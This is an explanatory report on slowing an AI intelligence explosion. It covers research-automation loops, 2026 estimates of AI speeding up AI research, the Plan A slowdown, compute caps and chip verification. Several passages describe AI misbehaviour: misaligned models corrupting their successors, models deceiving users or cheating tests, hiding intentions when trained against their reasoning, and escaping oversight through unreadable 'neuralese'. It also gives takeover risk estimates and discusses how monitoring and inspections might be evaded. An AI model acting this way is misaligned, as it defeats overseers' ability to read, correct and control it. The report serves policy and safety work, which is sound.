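# Proposals to slow an AI intelligence explosion: reversible compute, open research and shared power over AI

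## What an intelligence explosion is and who proposes to slow it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Because it could design a better one, Good concluded that it would be "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). The speed that counts as an explosion is subjective, but most writers have in mind years of advances arriving within months. Researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoid the related term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any help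 that AI gives to AI research and others only for a cycle that runs without humans.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which in practice means AI chips in data centres. Training creates a model by having a computer adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model does well on data or tasks. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Inference is running a finished model. Software progress means gains from better algorithms, training methods and data, rather than from more compute. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

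### The software loop and the hardware loops

Suppose an AI company has a model that can do a good part of its researchers' work, such as writing code, running experiments and suggesting changes to the training method. The company runs many copies of the model on chips it already owns. The copies help it find better algorithms and training data sooner than its human staff would have done alone, and it uses these to train a successor that is more capable or cheaper to run. The successor joins the research, so the next round starts with a larger and more capable workforce. No step in this cycle needs a new chip. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on software, because a company can redeploy an improved model almost at once, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

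Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an AI research workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this could be about ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that a model as good as a human expert would need no more compute to run than present models do. It also doesn't account for how many of the 20 million would duplicate each other's work.

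In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues describe two further loops that run through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI systems take over the design work of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, existing factories make better chips, and AI systems trained on those chips improve the next designs. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, and the extra chips are used for AI systems that design better robots. The delays differ greatly. A new frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) takes about three months to train, a new chip technology takes many months to reach the factories and fill a data centre, and a new factory takes years to build.

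Davidson and colleagues estimate from the record of past research that the chance of progress continuing to accelerate after full automation is about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with the chip technology loop added, and 90% with all three loops. They set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also expect the type of explosion to affect who gains from it. One driven by software would probably start in the United States and favour whoever owns the chips and the algorithms, while one that needed factories and robots would spread power more widely and draw in countries with a strong industrial base, including China. A software-driven explosion would therefore concentrate power the most, and it would also leave governments the least time to react.

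### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Once AI research is automated, progress will keep speeding up only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for research getting harder. As the easy ideas run out, each doubling of software quality (roughly, how much useful work a developer gets out of a given amount of compute) may take more effort than the last.

Suppose a fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips takes twelve months to double the number of AI researchers those chips can run. It then has twice the effective workforce for the second doubling. If that doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the first, it takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months. If it needs three times as much work, it takes 18 months.

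| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the one before | Returns to research effort (r) | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times | 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 |

The middle column gives r, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Much of the debate depends on this number. If r is 1.7, doubling the effort more than triples software quality, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies software quality by only about 1.5, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

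Chan and colleagues model this with the equation dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is effective research labour. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour adds (the table above takes λ as 1). Under full automation, E rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate increases only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

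The values of λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from the history of three branches of AI research. Their estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Software progress has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that starting pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

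I would not lean hard on the 17 months.

In two of the three branches, the credible intervals for r extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. By the ninth doubling, the laboratory in the model is doubling its software quality in about two weeks, although a frontier training run can take three months or more. The philosopher Toby Ord builds a general argument on this kind of delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which shows that growth cannot run away towards infinite speed unless the time for each trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. He adds that growth can still be faster than exponential without running away, so his result does not rule out an explosion in the ordinary sense.

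The need to run experiments could also slow an explosion. If the compute needed to test new ideas grows in proportion to the size of frontier models, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed, because some lessons from small experiments carry over to large models and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many.

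### How far automation had gone by November 2026

The laboratories' own figures show AI doing a fast-growing share of the work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In September it published an index that grades research tasks from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Claude "led" about 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means AL4, where the model does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. No work reached AL5. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks in its internal records. It used Claude to investigate how staff carried them out and a separate Claude model to grade the results, so the estimate of Claude's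 role relied on Claude's own assessments.

The share of tasks that AI does doesn't measure how fast the work gets done. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review of the code became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research changed a good deal within the year. Anthropic at first thought a doubling of its overall pace was far off and would take productivity gains roughly ten times those it was seeing. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that staff working about five times faster would be enough to double the pace. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion poorly supported, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak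 evidence. By the autumn, the documents Anthropic releases with its models put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and then at about 1.7 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR published the fullest outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its researchers spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They found that the models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a result quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for wider doubts, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the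 cause, and it tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of that came from AI assisting human researchers, and little from AI working alone.

A real acceleration seems likely, but whether it amounts to a doubling is uncertain. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The benchmarks cover tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also cannot examine much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details would give others a roadmap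 for going faster. He agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Even a firm doubling would fall short of an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test, called self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI must be able to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. Citing this analysis, Chan and colleagues wrote in September that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. Two of the economists warn in their note for METR that their numbers are a "very loose" first draft, and that they are least certain how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.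 They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's November figure does not show whether AI passes the stricter test, because Anthropic's training compute was still growing. METR also looked for obstacles that would stop further progress over the next twelve months and saw no significant ones, but it has little confidence in that finding.

### What researchers ask governments to prepare

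The September paper has 22 authors, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI research. The group expects AI to automate most of that research within a few years, and possibly all of it. By extending the recent trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, they tentatively project that it will be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

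Their most immediate request is that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of algorithmic improvement, and placing independent auditors inside some companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports this request, arguing that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance and that the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

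Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, such as a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, tools to verify compliance with future agreements, and ways to pause particular research workloads in a data centre. They also ask governments to prepare to live through an explosion, including with emergency plans and defences against AI-enabled biological attack. They want the constraints built and tested beforehand, but do not call for a slowdown now. They warn that a government could abuse badly designed constraints to hold back every company except a favoured one.

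### The dangers, and Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, names five dangers in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He worries most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can stop them. Chan and colleagues argue that automating research makes this worse, because people who no longer do the research lose the chance and the skill to spot faults, and a misaligned system could corrupt its successors. Another danger is concentration of power, because courts, legislatures and rival states can check a government or company only while it cannot vastly outthink them. War is a danger because a country that expects to fall decisively behind has a reason to strike first. Misuse covers attacks by terrorists and other weak actors. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health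 workers must give a vaccine to one person at a time. The last danger is mass unemployment, if AI takes over jobs faster than workers and governments can adjust.

More time would help with all five, but slowing an explosion might also delay medical cures by years or decades. Proposals differ in how much delay they seek. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, The Decoder reported. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading laboratories to slow down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

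The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote it. Larsen and Kokotajlo had also worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. By contrast, the AI Futures Project describes Plan A in its announcement, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation and not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for". Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the plan would spread the transition over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

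In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, outlines the events in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries agree in the late 2020s to regulate AI jointly. In the early 2030s they let capabilities rise again under a shared ceiling, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040 in the story, but the plan lets the pause continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

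The plan has four principles. The parties gain time by forbidding rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that AI keeps improving at a more ordinary pace. They require total research transparency, which means developers publish how they train frontier models but protect model weights and customers' data. They spread AI widely, so that many companies and countries reach similar capability and no single group has a decisive lead. They make the growth of compute reversible, so that if the agreement fails, the data centres built under it do not make possible a faster race than the one it stopped.

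## What the extra time is for, and what would be limited

Delaying superintelligence to 2040 lowers the risk only if people use the years well. One of Plan A's authors warns, in a separate defence of the plan, that the length of a slowdown is a poor guide to how much it reduces the chance of AI systems taking control. Five well-used years could reduce that chance more than ten years at a standstill. People who fear this outcome therefore disagree about what to limit. Some want to stop AI progress as early as possible, while others want it to continue slowly because they expect more capable AI to do much of the safety research.

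### What makes a year useful

The same author thinks that solving alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. Research would have to go fifty times as fast to fit 500 years of progress into a ten-year slowdown. Human researchers can't do that alone, but large numbers of fast, capable AI systems might. A pause that freezes AI at a low level of capability gives researchers more years but takes away most of this help.

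The research must also apply to the kind of system that developers go on to build. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If governments had halted AI development before then, safety researchers could have spent the whole pause studying systems that developers soon abandoned. Findings about a weak model may also fail to apply to a much stronger one.

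The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, uses the term "critical window" for the stretch of development when preparation achieves most. AI is then close enough to a dangerous capability for researchers to run experiments on the problem, and strong enough to help them, but not yet dangerous. A slowdown adds useful time only if it is in force during this window. A six-month pause beforehand would delay the window without lengthening it, and progress might then be faster than before because chips and algorithms would have kept improving during the pause.

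Nobody will know exactly when that is. Different dangers also have different windows. The one for mass unemployment might open when job losses have just begun and politicians have the most reason to act. Waiting inside a window also adds risk, because it gives thieves longer to steal the model weights and other developers longer to reach the same capability.

### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra money, compute or time needed to build an AI system in a safer way. The usual example is keeping a model's reasoning readable. Many models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a monitoring program can read this "chain of thought" and may notice a plan to deceive a user or cheat on a test. A model could instead reason in "neuralese", researchers' nickname for long sequences of internal numbers that never become words. That might be more efficient,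 but overseers could no longer read the reasoning.

A company that gives up neuralese while its rivals adopt it is at a disadvantage and may lose its customers. Under a verified agreement, all the companies can give it up together and use extra compute to make up for the lost efficiency. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) mentions algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. With such an algorithm, a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations yields only what the riskier method would yield with 10^25.

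*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, needing ten times as much computation sets developers back by about two years. No company could accept that delay in a race where competitors are a few months apart, but all of them could during a ten-year slowdown.

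Developers could also pay for other AI systems to monitor their models, or restrict what information passes between the AI agents they use internally. They could agree never to train against the chain of thought, since punishing a model for what it writes may teach it to hide its intentions. Judging which of these measures are worth their drawbacks takes detailed knowledge of how companies train their models. Under Plan A, published research would supply that knowledge.

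### Estimates of a great future

The author who defends well-used time over long delay has put numbers on the difference:

| Course of events | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, well executed | 95% |
| Ten years of a uniform slowdown | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

In the uniform slowdown, governments cap compute harshly and make no exception for safety research, because they can't tell it apart from work on capabilities. The last row is what Plan A calls Plan D, which the Japanese site Timewell summarises as a race at full speed. On these numbers, going from a crude slowdown to a good one makes a bigger difference (45 percentage points) than going from no slowdown to a crude one (30 points).

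These figures are one person's judgements, and the 95% assumes that the plan goes well. A colleague on the same team thinks an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If a breakdown returned the world to the 20% case, even odds of one would lower the 95% to about 58% and the 50% to 35%. Plan A's lead would shrink from 45 points to 23. A breakdown could also leave the world below 20%, because compute built during the slowdown would make the new race faster.

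Kokotajlo is more pessimistic overall. He thinks alignment is probably solvable, but he told Rodriguez and Cox that he does not expect people to solve it in time.

### The case against going too slowly

Plan A argues that the longest slowdown isn't necessarily the best, because prolonging one has serious drawbacks, mainly that the agreement has to survive every extra year. If a pause collapses early, governments will have used up political support, the leading developers may have lost their lead, and there will be more chips for the next race. Hidden projects add to the danger because they can keep advancing while lawful developers are paused. The researcher who made the estimates still thinks a crude slowdown is probably better than none, but can imagine one that leaves the world worse off.

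Dangerous models also take less computation to train over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes a thousand chips to train today will take about 333 next year, 12 after four years and 4 after five. As the number of chips falls, more people could build the model, and inspectors would have to watch more machines. Governments could slow this trend only by restricting research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

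A long halt would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, lists faster economic growth and new technologies among the possible benefits. Some of the delayed technologies might have protected people against other catastrophes, such as a pandemic. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

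Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accept that a halt gives up useful technology but regard the alternative as a gamble. An early human-level system may be unable to solve alignment quickly, and building a more capable one is more dangerous. Researchers would also need to know that the system was trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of one that wasn't. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could establish either with confidence. They add that even if alignment proved easy, governments would probably want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

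The two camps disagree because the AI systems most useful for alignment research are also the ones people have most reason to distrust. Holding AI at expert level could achieve far more than stopping well below it, provided people can check the work of an expert-level system. If they can't, the research may be worthless, and the system that produced it is a threat.

felipecalerof generally prefers slowing to pausing but describes conditions that would favour a pause. One is that danger rises abruptly with capability and gives no warning beforehand. Another is that safety work gets little easier as AI approaches the dangerous level, so researchers gain nothing by moving closer. A pause would also make sense if preparation took so long that only a complete stop could provide enough time.

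### A halt enforced through chips and training

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as that progress remains catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. It would limit training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not train at all above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025, took roughly four and five times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but no one could train another on that scale.

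Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half its nominal speed, sixteen would take two weeks to reach the lower training limit and four years to reach the upper one. The owner of a permitted cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, but a forbidden run would take more than about four years.

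That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. At the historical rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without any monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary gains.

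Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, because a limit on compute alone would let capability rise through better algorithms. They would allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the forbidden research, and governments would monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary here.

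The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council that other countries could join later. If a country tried to build superintelligence, the members would first use diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt its projects by other means.

A secret state programme or a country that never joined could defeat the halt. Chip controls would not stop a new kind of AI that needed little compute. If leaders suspected a hidden project, they would have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

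The halt also has to come early. Once someone has trained a model that can do much of AI research, people can use it to find better algorithms without training anything larger, so inspectors would have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained. Scher and colleagues thought their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, in 2025. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's research, so a government that adopted the proposal now could not safely assume that controls on training were enough.

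### A ceiling that rises and then holds

Plan A also begins with a stop, but a temporary one. In the scenario, governments have prepared by developing ways to modify chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project warns that without such preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

Capabilities then rise under a shared ceiling. Most of the increase is meant to come from additional compute, while regulation holds back better algorithms, because a hidden project can copy a leaked algorithm, whereas inspectors can watch a data centre and guards can protect it. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the result as a pause in software progress from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. One contributor to the project would instead restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving slowly. He guesses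 that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

The rest of society keeps changing rapidly during the mid-2030s pause, which holds AI at the level of the best human experts. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the scenario, the AI population doubles once or twice a year, and economic growth has already reached about 85% by 2032–33. Governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for compute.

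National regulators enforce the ceiling by deciding which training practices to allow, and governments bargain when the regulators disagree. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban because their safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough) depend on studying a model before release. A model that kept learning could pick up untested abilities. After threats and shouting between the two presidents, China agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

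A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that this is no way to settle disputes. A government about to put its economy at a rival's mercy would want to know the procedure before signing, and might refuse to sign without one. Bargaining between powerful states also does not guarantee a wise result. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and preferred to let governments work through cases as they arose. He thinks even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and he would welcome a better procedure. That may be right, but the level of the ceiling would still depend on what two leaders could agree on under pressure.

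*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* considers a different objection: with millions or hundreds of millions of AI systems at the level of top experts, somebody would produce superintelligence within a few years, well before 2040. It responds by asking who would do it, since regulators would closely control all research on lawful compute and the public could see that research. This answers the worry about lawful developers, but for everyone else the ceiling can be only as reliable as the search for hidden projects.

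### Caps and taxes on research compute

A government could limit the compute that companies use to improve AI capability, rather than limiting capability itself. Such proposals usually target the final training run, which accounts for only about 10% of research compute, according to an estimate felipecalerof cites for one laboratory in one year. The rest goes on experiments, failed runs and generating training data, and most algorithmic improvements come from that work. In June 2026 felipecalerof therefore proposed limiting all research compute, in three layers.

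The outermost limit is a fixed cap on the research compute that a company may use in a year. Below the cap, a tax starts at a set threshold and rises more and more steeply with use. A separate cap applies to any single training run, so that a company can't use its whole allowance on one very large model. For example, if the annual cap is 100 units and the tax starts at 40, a start-up that uses 5 units pays no tax, and a company that uses 60 pays a moderate rate on 20 of them. A company at 95 units pays a very high tax on each additional unit, and it can't go above 100 even if it is willing to pay more.

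The cap guards against dangers that might appear suddenly at some level of capability, such as loss of control. The tax suits harms that grow gradually, and it lets companies keep their most valuable research while dropping the rest. As research becomes more profitable, companies will pay more to do it, so a tax at a fixed rate will limit research less and less. A regulator could adjust both, and could raise the cap for a company with an approved safety case, which would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

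Some central body would have to set the limits and check the companies' internal records. It might also set automatic triggers in advance, because AI could advance faster than officials can meet and decide. The body could roughly estimate a company's research compute by subtracting what the company uses for customers from the total it owns. A dishonest company could still label research as customer use, or split itself into several firms with a cap each. Some work, such as generating synthetic data, is hard to classify even in good faith. Caps on individual companies also hold back only the leaders, so their followers catch up, and published discoveries continue to help everyone.

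None of this directly controls how fast AI takes over jobs, since that depends on how widely employers use the models that already exist. To control that pace, felipecalerof proposes a deployment tax that rises with the model's capability, assuming that weaker systems mostly help workers and stronger ones mostly replace them. A flat tax on every token would discourage both kinds of use, and a ban on new data centres would also affect specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

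The assumption may be wrong, and felipecalerof would have governments check employment data before imposing the tax. Capability is hard to measure for tax purposes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit how high the rate can go. If a free model does the job nearly as well, employers will switch to it and pay nothing.

### Fixed shares of compute, and their alternatives

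In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded with proposals for American regulation, which it had worked out in about a week and called tentative. The central proposal would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing more capable models.

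Independent auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the division. They would check that the company had published the results and nearly all the code, so they would not have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety research, which is often unclear even to the people doing it. If a company used this share to improve capabilities, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit.

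Companies may keep their best models and methods out of published safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5% of compute for safety research and raising that share once the rules work. It assumes in its projections that published safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

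Companies could also get around the rule through the customers' share, if an outside firm bought access to a model, used it to generate training data and sold the data back. The proposal therefore forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. If the customers' share rose to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause on training, though companies could still prepare training data in advance and their human staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

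Under a fixed share, the compute allowed for capabilities would also grow as a company added chips. If the share were 5%, a company that expanded its stock of chips twentyfold would have as much compute for capabilities as it once had in total. A related problem, according to the AI Futures Project, is that most of the time gained comes at relatively low capability levels. The group would rather slow down late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greater and AI can contribute more to safety research.

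As an alternative, they suggest that companies could use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. This rule would have its largest effect when progress is very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. If progress is slow, the older model is nearly as good, and the rule would hold companies back little. The rule would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successor. Auditors would have to recognise when a company was using a newer model for research, which the authors think they could learn to do.

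The authors would prefer to limit risk directly, if the government could run such a system well. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap the weighted average of their estimates. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to pay for safer methods.

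In one example, the step from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation lowers that chance to around 40%, a target that is translated into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for three leading companies. If that applies to each company separately, the combined risk reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the slowdown extended the step to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the same total. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

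Nobody has a proven way to measure such risks to within a fraction of a percent, and companies would pressure the assessors to give low estimates. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares are cruder but harder to abuse in this way, because every company faces the same percentages and an auditor can count chips.

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether limits should begin earlier. Under the Institute for Progress's proposal, the government would first specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Incentives would then lead companies that pass the threshold to move compute and staff from those activities to customer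 services or to making automated research safer.

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could impose limits today with little preparation. A reader of its proposals disputes this on legal grounds. No American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so an agency would have no clear authority to impose such rules. Congress could pass a new law, but the reader doubts it would do so in time.

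## How each side could check the other

A government has little reason to hold back its own AI if it can't tell whether its rival is holding back too. Verification means gathering enough evidence to be justifiably confident that another party is following the rules. Most proposals for AI rely on evidence about chips, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories and need a lot of electricity, while a better training method may fit on a few pages of notes. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could check now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training or to inference. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, governments could verify compliance with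 rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Counting the chips

Plan A starts with new chips because the fewest companies handle them. Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, such as those of TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC. The two governments would order these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors would check that they did. Astral Codex Ten calls this step easy because it tightens existing restrictions.

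Existing chips are harder to account for, because their makers have already sold them. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are difficult to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers. Owners would have to move their chips to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other country would visit to check that monitoring equipment was in place and nobody had tampered with it.

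American export controls have already partly tested this kind of record-keeping, with discouraging results. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate is not publicly documented.

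Tracing individual shipments reveals even less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy little more than 400 H100s.

Smuggled chips may still be traceable, though. The smugglers were hiding from American officials, and the buyers had no duty to tell anyone what they owned. Under an agreement, China would have to declare its chips or risk the collapse of a deal it had chosen to sign. Plan A's scenario also has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even if China hid all of Epoch's 660,000, they would be only about 0.3% of the total.

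Monitoring devices don't help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for such devices, does not cover chip tracking. It describes tracking as a very important problem whose solutions will probably be more political than technical.

### Telling inference from training

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Inference-only verification is a set of checks to show that chips are running finished models for users and not training new ones. It would let a country keep using its data centres commercially during a pause.

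One method relies on the fact that training a model sends far more data through a data centre's cables than answering users' questions does. In training, thousands of chips adjust the same model and must keep exchanging corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections at one byte each is a terabyte. A rack of chips that answers users' questions mostly handles text, perhaps a few megabytes a second. Inspectors could therefore remove the fast network between racks and limit each rack's remaining connection to, say, 10 megabytes a second. Sending one set of corrections would then take 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A limit this tight would also obstruct legitimate services that produce video.

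How much this would slow covert training is disputed. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that training would be 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient if inspectors also restricted how operators group their machines. The company, a start-up that develops verification technology, says operators could adopt this method quickly. A self-described non-expert who worked through Plan A's version estimated a slowdown of only about ten times, because some training methods exchange corrections much less often. There is little evidence on how well those methods work for frontier models. If a government secretly used all its declared chips for training, a thousandfold slowdown would leave it with the equivalent of 0.1% of them, and a tenfold slowdown with 10%.

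A stricter method checks the computations themselves. An optical splitter sends part of the light in a fibre-optic cable to a recording device called a network tap. The tap stores a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that would differ if anyone changed the message. The data centre's operator keeps the messages. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching messages to a separate computer. That computer runs the approved model on the recorded question and checks whether its answer matches the recorded one. The operator doesn't know in advance which messages the verifier will pick, so it can't prepare honest records for those alone.

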